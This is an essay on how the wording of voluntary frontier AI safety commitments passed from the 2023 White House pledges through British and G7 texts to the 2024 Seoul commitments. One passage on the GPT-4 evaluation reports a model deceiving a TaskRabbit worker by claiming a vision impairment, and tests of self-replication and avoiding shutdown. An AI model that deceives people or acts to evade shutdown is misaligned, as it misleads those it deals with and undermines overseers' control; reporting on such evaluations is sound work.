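# How the wording of frontier AI commitments passed from the White House to Seoul, 2023 to 2024

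## The four documents and how borrowing between them can be shown

Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments obtained or issued four voluntary texts on how companies should develop and release the most capable AI systems. The first was a set of promises that American companies made to the White House. Next came a British request for company safety policies, a code of conduct from the G7 (the group of seven large industrial democracies), and then a second set of company promises, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul. The texts share much wording, from single terms to whole clauses. Some of this overlap comes from copying, but some may not, and comparing the wording is not enough to tell which.

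### The four texts

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight numbered promises by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies "commit" to something under each heading, such as testing models before release or guarding them against theft. Officials also issued a fact sheet that day that restated the eight promises in looser language. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined on 12 September. Officials called the promises a "bridge to government action" in the announcement, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence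 Companies* (2023).

That same September, Michelle Donelan, the British Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to outline their safety policies, and they published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, and on 27 October the government also published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which describes possible practices in each. Officials described this guidance as a "potential menu" for the few organisations at the frontier. They used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

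Three days later the G7 leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which lists eleven actions. It is addressed to all organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, whether companies, universities, civil society groups or public bodies. The code is voluntary guidance, and its usual verbs are "should" and "are encouraged to". In an accompanying statement, the leaders called on developers to commit to applying it (G7, 2023).

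The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 are again written as promises. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists its 16 first signatories, which include Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China as well as the American companies. The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", and each signatory undertakes to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will manage severe risks from its models. Close versions of the eight White House commitments appear in an unnumbered opening passage, separate from the eight numbered paragraphs.

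### Timeline, May 2023 to May 2024

- 20 May 2023: At their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders tell ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, for discussions on generative AI by the end of the year.
- 31 May 2023: Margrethe Vestager, a vice president of the European Commission, promises a draft voluntary code within weeks after a meeting with American officials, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023).
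- 8 June 2023: News of a British summit on AI safety reaches the press, as in Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023).
- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments.
- 7 September 2023: The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) publish ten draft principles and plan a code of conduct on the basis of them.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join the White House commitments.
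- September 2023: Donelan sends the British request.
- 19 September 2023: Ministers give Parliament the place and dates of the summit, Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).
- 13 October 2023: The Commission opens a survey on the G7 draft, the European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The ten principles have become eleven, as Davies notes in *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*.
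- 27 October 2023: The British government publishes the Emerging Processes paper, and companies publish their policies.
- 30 October 2023: The G7 issues the Hiroshima code. President Biden signs an executive order on AI the same day, as reported in VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park, and 28 governments sign a declaration. South Korea agrees to co-host the next meeting, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
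- 21 May 2024: Britain and South Korea announce the Seoul commitments on the first day of the two-day summit described in the UK Government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

### Why the wording of a voluntary text matters

None of the four texts legally binds companies, because none is a rule made by a legislature or an authorised regulator, or a contract that a court will enforce. None sets a penalty either. Within days, the law firm Jones Day called the White House commitments non-binding in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), and British officials warned that their paper "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

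Voluntary promises about testing have shown the weakness of this arrangement, since Britain could not compel developers to submit their models. At Bletchley four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024 three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. More than two years later Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

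The exact words matter because people still use them. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, so anyone who wants to know whether a promise has lapsed must compare its words with those of the regulation. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has run a scheme in which developers report on what they do under each of the Hiroshima code's eleven actions, and 25 organisations had filed reports by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The headings that drafters chose in autumn 2023 now determine which questions those developers answer. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records additional organisations as signatories on 7 February 2025, which agreed to wording that others had settled the previous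 May.

Companies that have already accepted a phrase will presumably accept it again more readily than a new one, so an official drafting a later document for a summit deadline has a good reason to copy it.

### Explanations other than copying

When a phrase from a July text also appears in an October text, copying is only one possible explanation. Both drafters may have taken it from an older text, or the phrase may be common in their field. They may also have independently found the same answer to the same problem and described it in similar words.

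Shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing when it is unusual. In an invented example, a bakery in Leeds and a school canteen in Cork both put up the notice "may contain traces of nuts". Neither cook has seen the other's notice. Each took the words from a supplier's packet or already knew them, as most people who sell food do. But if both notices continued "including the almonds Mrs Doyle grates on Thursdays", no packet would explain the match, and it would be hard to believe that the two kitchens came up with those words separately.

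The documents of 2023 give some support to each of these explanations. A common source is plausible because the White House text refers companies to the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and the G7 wrote that its code builds on the OECD's existing AI principles. If a phrase appears in one of those older documents, it is poor evidence that the G7 copied the White House. If it appears in neither, a common source is less likely but still possible, since the phrase could have come from a company policy or an unpublished draft.

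When the documents share only a single term, the most likely explanation is common vocabulary. All four texts mention red-teaming, the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), called red-teaming "a term of art" and said many AI companies already did it. Its appearance in all four texts is therefore almost no evidence of borrowing.

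The best evidence for convergence is a statement Vestager made seven weeks before the White House published its commitments. She named watermarking (marking AI-made content so that others can recognise it) and external audits as possible parts of a voluntary code, according to Information Age's *EU/US global AI code of conduct ‘within weeks’*. Watermarking was already being discussed, and the G7 did not need the White House text to think of it. But Vestager had just met American officials, so even this example does not clearly show two parties reaching the same idea independently.

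### What each kind of evidence can prove

The most direct evidence of borrowing is a string of 27 identical words. The White House and the G7 both wanted developers to examine what their models could do in cyberattacks, and both passages end with these words, which include the concession that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Just before the shared words, systems "aid" the discovery of vulnerabilities in the American version and "enable" it in the G7's.

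Suppose, very roughly, that two writers working separately each had two equally good choices at every word. They would agree on all 27 words with a probability of 1 in 2²⁷, or about 1 in 134 million. This makes a chance match look too unlikely, because words come in clusters ("bearing in mind" is usually followed by "that"). But even if only thirteen of the words were free choices, the probability would be 1 in 8,192, and that assumes both writers had already decided to make the same concession at the same point in a similar list. Coincidence is therefore not a serious explanation for the match, and neither is professional vocabulary, since no term of art runs to 27 words. Both writers could still have drawn on a common source.

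Small differences in wording can narrow down which version a drafter used. In the White House fact sheet, companies report on "areas" of appropriate and inappropriate use, while the full text uses "domains". The G7 ministers wrote "domains" in September, and the word appears again in the October code and the Seoul commitments, so it probably comes from the full text rather than the fact sheet. But by May 2024 three published documents contained the "domains" phrase, so the phrase alone cannot show which of them the Seoul drafters used.

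Establishing which document borrowed from which is a separate problem. Publication dates usually settle it, though they show when officials finished a document, not when somebody first wrote a given sentence. The G7 process had begun two months before the White House commitments came out, and the White House had consulted 20 governments about them, including those of Japan, South Korea and Britain. Later drafters could have borrowed wording through that consultation, but foreign officials could also have suggested wording to Washington, so the consultation proves only that they were in contact.

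Leftovers, meaning text that made sense in its old setting but does not fit the new one, are better evidence of the direction of borrowing. The Hiroshima code is guidance, and no developer had promised anything under it at publication, yet one sentence begins "Organizations making these commitments". The White House text repeatedly uses "Companies making this commitment", where the phrase fits. Copying errors are similar evidence. The White House listed weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", while the G7 version lacks a comma and reads "design acquisition". A copyist could easily have turned the first list into the second, but the reverse is much harder to explain.

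Even so, a leftover shows only that a passage began in a different kind of document, not which one. The G7 might have first drafted its code as a set of pledges, in which case the stray "commitments" would come from its own earlier draft. A leftover inside or beside a long shared string is far more convincing than either alone. Spelling is the weakest kind of leftover, because plenty of writers mix s and z spellings without copying anybody. The Seoul text has "organisations" with an s but "incentivize" and "prioritize" with a z, which suggests pasting from an American text but doesn't establish it.

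Sometimes the issuer names a source. British officials wrote in the Emerging Processes paper that six of their nine areas were ones that many leading companies had "committed to in July 2023". This is good evidence that the six topics came from the White House commitments, but it does not prove that any particular sentence under them did, because a drafter can reuse a heading and write new text below it. A missing acknowledgement is even weaker evidence. The G7 named the OECD principles as a foundation of its code but did not mention the White House commitments, although the code shares those 27 words with them. Governments acknowledge sources when it is useful to do so, and the G7 members may not have wanted to present their joint code as an American text with additions.

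Only testimony from those involved can reveal who proposed a phrase and who resisted it, but it is also the evidence most exposed to faulty memory and self-interest. In a UK Government press release, the South Korean minister, Lee, said that AI companies had established the Seoul commitments in collaboration with the two governments "during" the summit. The statement is valuable because it makes the companies co-authors, but "during" cannot be taken literally, since the governments published the finished text on the opening day. British ministers were similarly loose in November 2023, when they told Parliament that companies had published their policies in response to the Emerging Processes paper. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) notes that the company sent its answers in a letter dated 5 October. The letter answered the September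 request and came three weeks before the Emerging Processes paper appeared, so a historian who relied on the ministers' account alone would put the texts in the wrong order.

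## The White House commitments of July 2023

The document of 21 July 2023 opens with a page on which the Biden administration sets out three duties that AI companies owe the public: safety, security and trust. A three-page list of eight promises follows, each with a one-sentence heading and an explanatory paragraph. The headings are broad and easy to copy, and the paragraphs contain most of the detail and limits. The 27 words that the Hiroshima code shares with the White House text come from one of the paragraphs, while the opening passage of the Seoul commitments follows the headings.

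### The eight promises

The first commitment on the White House list is headed "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. The paragraph under the heading narrows this to "major public releases of new models within scope", which leaves out a model that a company uses only in-house. It also requires companies to draw on independent experts and give "significant attention" to five matters: whether a system makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain or use, whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws, what happens when it works with tools or controls physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it is biased. Companies also promise to research how models reach their decisions and to publish their testing procedures.

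The heading on information sharing commits companies only to "work toward" it. The paragraph beneath gives them one definite duty, which is to set up or join a forum that develops common safety standards. The forum "can" pass on news of emerging threats, but companies don't have to ensure that it does, and they will engage with governments "as appropriate". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Four companies could hardly have planned it from scratch in that time, so the clause probably describes something they already meant to do.

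The companies make two promises about security. The first is to "invest in" safeguards for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Companies will give access only to staff whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats and store unreleased weights in a secure environment. The second promise is to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, either by offering bounties, contests or prizes or by adding their AI systems to an existing bug bounty scheme (a standing offer of rewards for reported flaws).

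According to the fact sheet, companies agreed that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre called this a "gaping hole" in a line-by-line commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), because anybody can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. The full text of the commitments omits the phrase and has no rule about when a company may release weights on purpose.

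The first promise under trust is to mark AI-made audio and images. Companies need not mark content that people can readily tell from reality, the default voices of AI assistants, or anything from a system they introduced before they had a watermark. They also promise to build tools to check whether a piece of content came from their own system. The promise does not cover text, although the fact sheet refers simply to "content". Caleb Withers of CNAS thought the omission of text was a missed opportunity, since the most powerful systems of the day mostly produced text.

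The commitment to public reporting is the most specific of the eight. Under its heading, companies will report their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and societal risks. The text under the heading requires a report for every significant new release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the important limitations, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of tests of its "fitness for deployment".

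Those last words are the closest the list comes to linking tests with decisions. Ee and O'Brien noted that companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect a release. As the commitments are worded, a company could find that its model helps people build weapons, report the finding and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight promises. The introductory page mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but nothing in the list makes release conditional on meeting that duty.

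The remaining two promises are vague in both heading and paragraph. Under a heading about research on societal risks, companies "commit generally" to several good causes, some of which are not research, such as protecting children and empowering trust and safety teams. Under the last heading, they promise to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to address society's greatest challenges. In the paragraph, they promise only to support research and development on problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, to support training for workers and students, and to help citizens understand the technology. This promise is odd in a list of safeguards because a company can keep much of it by building more AI.

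### Which models the promises cover, and for how long

A scope clause above the list of commitments limits any promise that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so these models are themselves exempt. Tim Fist of CNAS noted that the model-specific promises would not cover any system as capable as GPT-4 or less capable.

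The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the clause has covered more and more models as the industry has moved past GPT-4. If it means the day a company releases its model, the clause covers only a model that outperforms every competitor, and the developer of the second-best model need not test it. The five examples favour the fixed date, but the drafters didn't specify which they meant.

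Five of the eight paragraphs contain the words "in scope" or "within scope", but none of the headings does. Anyone who copied one of those five headings without its paragraph therefore left out the limit on scope.

An earlier draft may have been broader. The day before the announcement, Gulf News reported that a draft covered "the most powerful existing AI models" as well as future ones, and that the promises would expire when Congress legislated on the same issues. If the report was accurate, the drafters exempted every existing model at the last moment. But the reporter may have paraphrased loosely, since the eight items in the draft match the final eight.

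The final text no longer mentions Congress. The promises last until regulations cover the same issues, and the clause does not name a country. The United States still had no such national regulations in 2026, when *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (Subramanian, 2026) referred to state laws that had emerged "in the absence of national AI regulation". A company could still argue that those state laws, or the European Union's AI Act, had already ended some of its promises. The government has not cancelled the promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they remained in place after Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded.

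### Where the wording came from

The list names only one outside document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which appears in the paragraph on information sharing as an example of the standards that companies might adopt together. NIST had released it six months earlier, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The reference shows that the drafters had the framework in mind, but not that they took any wording from it. Ee and O'Brien observe that documents like the NIST framework often include national security alongside privacy and fairness, whereas the commitments give it more prominence.

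The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, comes much closer to the wording of the red-teaming paragraph. It includes a system card that describes the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. Four of the five items in the White House list have a near match in the card, and the fifth, bias, has a looser one.

| Subject | White House list, July 2023 | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 |
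|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "develop, acquire, or disperse" |
| Cyberattacks | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "aid in computer vulnerability discovery, assessment, and exploitation" |
| Tools | "system interaction and tool use" | "Interactions with other systems", with tests of GPT-4 "augmented with other tools" |
| Copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | "autonomously replicate", with a footnote on "self-replication" |
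| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "Harms of representation, allocation, and quality of service" |

The longest phrase the two lists share is "vulnerability discovery", an ordinary term in computer security. The lists also differ in content, since OpenAI's testers examined nuclear weapons and the White House list omits them. The choice of topics is better evidence of a link, because government documents of the time did not usually list self-copying and tool use beside weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI was one of the seven companies in the talks. The testing methods are also similar. OpenAI had engaged more than 50 outside experts and run its own internal tests, and the White House list requires both internal and external testing with "independent domain experts". The system card is therefore a likely but unproven source of the red-teaming paragraph.

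The item about copying has the clearest background, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, had already tested early versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave it. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The testers then examined whether this combination, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They broke this down into tasks such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, sending a deceptive email to a chosen target and hiring people online for small jobs. In one example, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

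ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The result was preliminary, since ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version. ARC's testing team, later renamed METR, also evaluated Anthropic's Claude, according to the title page of its *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). So by March 2023 the same small group had evaluated models from two of the seven companies. The drafters probably took the item from this work, since the quotation marks around "self-replicate" suggest that they were using somebody else's term.

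The team's full report has a phrase even closer to the White House one. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, studied whether AI agents could "create copies of themselves". But the published report is unlikely to be the source, because *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the team's proposal to July 2023, the same month as the commitments. The report and the commitments probably both reflect how testers already talked. In the 2025 experiments, AI systems did copy themselves without human help, but the results are not directly comparable with ARC's. The 2025 test required a system to copy itself onto a target machine and run there, whereas ARC had also examined whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

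Another probable source of the wording is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a research paper of May 2023. Its table of "dangerous capabilities" includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to break out of its local environment and spread. The phrase "dangerous capabilities" also appears in the White House paragraph on reporting, and the heading on information sharing has "dangerous or emergent capabilities". However, the drafters could easily have picked up a two-word phrase by another route, such as conversation with company staff.

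Other proposed links are possible but unconfirmed. Fist connected the scope clause with a recent white paper on frontier AI regulation, two of whose authors worked at CNAS, but said only that the white paper argued for regulating the same kind of model. JD Supra's legal commentary *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* describes the commitments as echoing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. Both documents address bias and privacy, but so do many others. The promise on model weights may have been influenced by a meeting on cybersecurity threats that the White House held after talks with four chief executives in May 2023. According to AGORA's copy of the fact sheet, the companies had asked for that meeting.

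### What changed in September

When eight more companies joined on 12 September, officials gave them a revised list, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). Its eight headings and the paragraphs for the last six promises are identical to those of July, but it omits the introductory page.

The biggest change is in the scope clause. The September text covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", and it drops the list of named models. Suppose the best model in the industry scores 90 on a general test and a smaller company's best model scores 50. If the smaller company then releases a model that scores 60, the September clause covers it but the July clause does not. Several of the new companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most powerful general model, so the model-specific promises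 might never have applied to them under the July clause.

The new clause also has a gap, because it doesn't cover models weaker than a company's best, however many of them the company releases. It is unclear whether the original seven companies ever accepted the clause. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints the July wording.

The other changes mostly soften the text. The list now covers "generative AI (foundation) model technology" instead of AI technology in general. A new sentence adds that companies' responsibilities differ by role and that companies will manage risks according to what each system can do. In the red-teaming paragraph, testers need to examine the five matters only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier makes sense for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to copy itself, but it also lets each company decide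 what is relevant.

Somebody also added a legal qualification, "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", in two places. It fits the paragraph on information sharing, where it limits what companies may pass on. It is misplaced in the red-teaming paragraph, where it qualifies the companies' statement that they "understand that ... robust red-teaming is essential" rather than any action. The awkward placement suggests that somebody added it late, perhaps lawyers for one of the new companies, but no public document identifies who.

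If a later document repeats the qualification or the phrase "where relevant to the model's capabilities", it is probably based on the September version. The 27 words on cyberattacks can't show which version a later document used, because they are identical in both.

### Allies and an international code

At the end of the July introduction, the administration says it will work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI. The fact sheet of the same day instead has "a strong international framework". The first wording is more notable because the G7 called its October text a code of conduct. However, Vestager had been promising a voluntary code since May, so the White House may have been repeating a term already in use between Washington and Brussels. The sentence shows that American officials wanted an international code, but not that they planned to base it on the companies'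 eight promises.

According to the fact sheet, officials wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process, the British summit on AI safety and India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI. They had already consulted 20 governments: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in Europe; Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in Asia and the Pacific; Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas; Kenya and Nigeria in Africa; and Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East.

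The list includes the other six G7 countries and both hosts of the Seoul summit, but not China or the European Union, which takes part in the G7 alongside its member states. The governments that later issued the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments had therefore heard about the American promises before the public did, although nobody has published a record of what officials showed them or how they replied.

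In September the White House named the same 20 governments but described their role differently. In July it said it had consulted them "on the voluntary commitments". In September it said it had consulted them "in developing these commitments", which implies that they had a chance to influence the text. The new wording may be more accurate or just more diplomatic. If it is accurate, a phrase that the American list shares with a G7 or British document may have come from the Japanese or British government.

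In July, observers saw little sign that other countries would follow. Michael Depp of CNAS found it "conspicuous" that no other government had issued similar commitments despite all these conversations. His colleague Noah Greene thought intergovernmental organisations were too slow to develop significant international standards for AI. The Hiroshima code appeared 101 days after the American announcement. That was quick for the G7, but the code was voluntary and fell short of the standards Greene had in mind.

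### How much the wording commits a company to

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight promises. These were the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Scoring was difficult because the wording is indefinite and includes no test of when a company has done enough. The researchers therefore took 30 short extracts from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator. A company earned a point for each indicator if it had published adequate evidence by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was about 53%. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%.

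| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reports by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Marking of AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The study's abstract gives the average score for model weights as 17%, but its results section gives 23%. The whole difference is due to Palantir, which has full marks in the table of scores and none in the text. Without Palantir's marks, the average is 17%. The 92% average for marking content is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

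A company can score low without having broken a promise. Only the promise on public reporting requires companies to publish much, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some indicators are also stricter than the text of the commitments. Companies may satisfy the promise on outside reports either by creating bounties or by extending an existing scheme, but Wang and colleagues made these two separate indicators, so Adobe got half marks for doing one. If either is enough, as the wording allows, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise in full, and the average score for it rises from 34% to 50%. The indicator on the coverage of red-teaming is also too strict for the companies that signed in September, because it quotes the July sentence, which lacks the words "where relevant" in their version.

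Other wording was so loose that almost anything counted. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. To keep a consistent baseline, the researchers credited companies for steps that fitted the commitments even when other conduct contradicted them. They also doubted whether promises this general were meaningful.

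The scorers' disagreements also suggest that the commitments are ambiguous. Two scorers separately marked every company on every indicator, using the same evidence, and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or about 76%. They would have agreed on about half if they had tossed coins. Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial, but they also name the ambiguity of the commitments as a main cause of the 117 disagreements. A company and a regulator with opposed interests would presumably disagree more often.

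Their appendix gives the exact source of each indicator. Only six of the 30 extracts come from the headings: one on internal red-teaming, two on information sharing and three on public reporting. The other 24 come from the paragraphs. These include every indicator for the weights, bounty and watermark promises, so a later text that repeated only those headings would contain nothing the researchers had used to assess those promises.

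## The British request for company safety policies before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan wrote to leading AI companies to ask how they kept their models safe. Each company wrote its own answer under headings that her officials supplied, whereas the White House had obtained a single set of promises in wording that every company accepted. The headings drew heavily on those July commitments, and several companies quoted the commitments in their answers.

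### The replies and their dates

Anthropic's letter of 5 October is the earliest reply with a known date. AGORA dates Meta's reply to 20 October and those of Microsoft and OpenAI to 26 October. The replies went online with the Emerging Processes paper on 27 October, five days before the summit. Some companies had therefore finished their replies before officials published the practices that outsiders soon used to grade them. Those companies may have seen drafts of the paper, since the UK Government acknowledged working with companies throughout its development.

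Official sources differ on how many companies replied. The UK Government press notice of 27 October lists six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) also gave six that day. The UK Government page that collects the policies, also dated 27 October, lists seven, as does the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023) on the summit website. The seventh is Inflection, which ministers also named in their statement to the UK Parliament on 9 November.

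Inflection joined the list late. AGORA dates the reply from Inflection (2023) to 30 October, three days after the press notice. A day later, MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) called the company "a late addition to the list" in a footnote. (MIRI is an American research institute that wants AI development to stop.) Officials evidently added Inflection to the page and left the old date in place. It is less clear whether Inflection received the September letter and answered slowly, or officials approached it only shortly before the summit.

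With Inflection included, the British list matches the first seven companies to join the White House commitments, which Inflection's July announcement, *The precautionary principle*, had named. It includes none of the eight companies that joined in September. This is only weak evidence that officials worked from the American list, because anyone choosing the leading developers that autumn would have picked most of the same companies.

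### Eight commitments become six areas

The Emerging Processes paper divides its nine areas into three groups. The first contains only responsible capability scaling. The second contains six areas that companies had "committed to in July 2023", with no mention of the White House, and the third contains two "additional" areas. Readers can easily work out from the headings how eight commitments became six areas.

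| White House commitment | British area | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 2. Model Evaluations and Red Teaming | Tests throughout a model's life, including after release |
| 2. Information sharing | 3. Model Reporting and Information Sharing | Merged with commitment 6 |
| 3. Security of model weights | 4. Security Controls Including Securing Model Weights | Extended to whole systems and their supply chains |
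| 4. Reports by outsiders | 5. Reporting Structure for Vulnerabilities | More about handling reports, less about rewards |
| 5. Marking of AI-made audio and images | 6. Identifiers of AI-generated Material | Heading no longer limited to audio and images |
| 6. Public reporting | 3. Model Reporting and Information Sharing | Merged with commitment 2 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 7. Prioritising Research on Risks Posed by AI | "Societal" removed from the heading |
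| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | Dropped |

The merger of commitments 2 and 6 had the largest effect. The British paper goes much further than the July promise to "work toward" sharing information with governments. It suggests that before training a model, a company could tell the authorities how much computing power it will use, describe the training data and explain why the run is not too dangerous. It also suggests reporting security incidents and near misses. Officials recognised that reports to the public differ from reports to governments, but they put both under one heading, which let companies answer whichever half they found easier. In that part of its reply, OpenAI (2023) described the system cards it publishes for new models and did not mention reporting to governments.

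The eighth commitment was the only one about the benefits of AI, and it didn't fit a list of safety measures. Its subject became one of the summit's five objectives, on using AI "for good globally". Google DeepMind (2023) restored the subject in its reply, which ends with a long section called "AI for Good". The reply's introduction also repeats some of the commitment's wording, saying that an industry forum will support work on "climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats". The White House had used exactly those words to describe society's greatest challenges.

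The British text under the headings is mostly new, but at least one list looks borrowed. The White House was concerned about help with weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The UK Government suggested testing whether models help people in "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". The same four activities appear in the same order, and both texts leave out nuclear weapons. Direct borrowing is the simplest explanation, since officials acknowledged that the area originated in the July commitments.

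Other items on the British list of things to test are worded differently from the White House list. British officials used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model that copies itself. The term also appears in the replies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not in the White House list. The officials added deception and manipulation. Their item on cyberattacks is short and omits the concession about defensive uses, so the 27 words that the White House list shares with the G7's Hiroshima code did not reach the code through the British list.

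### An earlier set of headings

The company replies suggest that officials changed the list between September and publication. Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used headings that differ from the published ones:

| Published heading | Heading in the three replies |
|---|---|
| Reporting Structure for Vulnerabilities | Reporting structure for vulnerabilities found after model release |
| Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse | Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse |
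| Prioritising Research on Risks Posed by AI | Priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks |

Donelan's letter is the most likely source of the three companies' shared headings, which they are unlikely to have chosen independently. They could also have agreed on the headings through the Frontier Model Forum, but this is less likely because Meta was not one of its four founders.

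If so, the published version is closer to the White House text than the letter was. The White House heading on research begins "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", and the published heading follows that phrasing but drops "societal". The order also changed. The replies from Meta and Google DeepMind put vulnerabilities and misuse before security, whereas the paper lists the six inherited areas in the order of the July commitments and moves misuse to the end with the other additions. Officials may therefore have worked out the division into one, six and two in October, after they had asked their questions.

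Anthropic's reply complicates this account. Anthropic states that its web page gives the answers from its letter of 5 October, yet most of the page's headings match those the government published. The company may have relabelled its answers before putting them online. The page's last heading still has "audit", as do the other three replies, whereas the government's has "audits". Microsoft (2023) already used the newer order on 26 October, so officials had probably circulated the revised list by then. Inflection, writing after the government's list was published, copied the heading with its British spelling, "Prioritising", but wrote "prioritizing" in the text below.

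Google DeepMind recalled a request about "7 areas", but its reply covers all nine subjects. The number could be a mistake or could come from a shorter list, and only the request letter could show which.

### What the British added

Officials justified going beyond the July commitments in one sentence, saying that managing the risks would "likely require further measures than those already committed to". They added responsible capability scaling, under which a company decides in advance what level of risk will trigger safeguards or a pause. They also added two areas dealing with stages of a model's life that the White House list barely covered.

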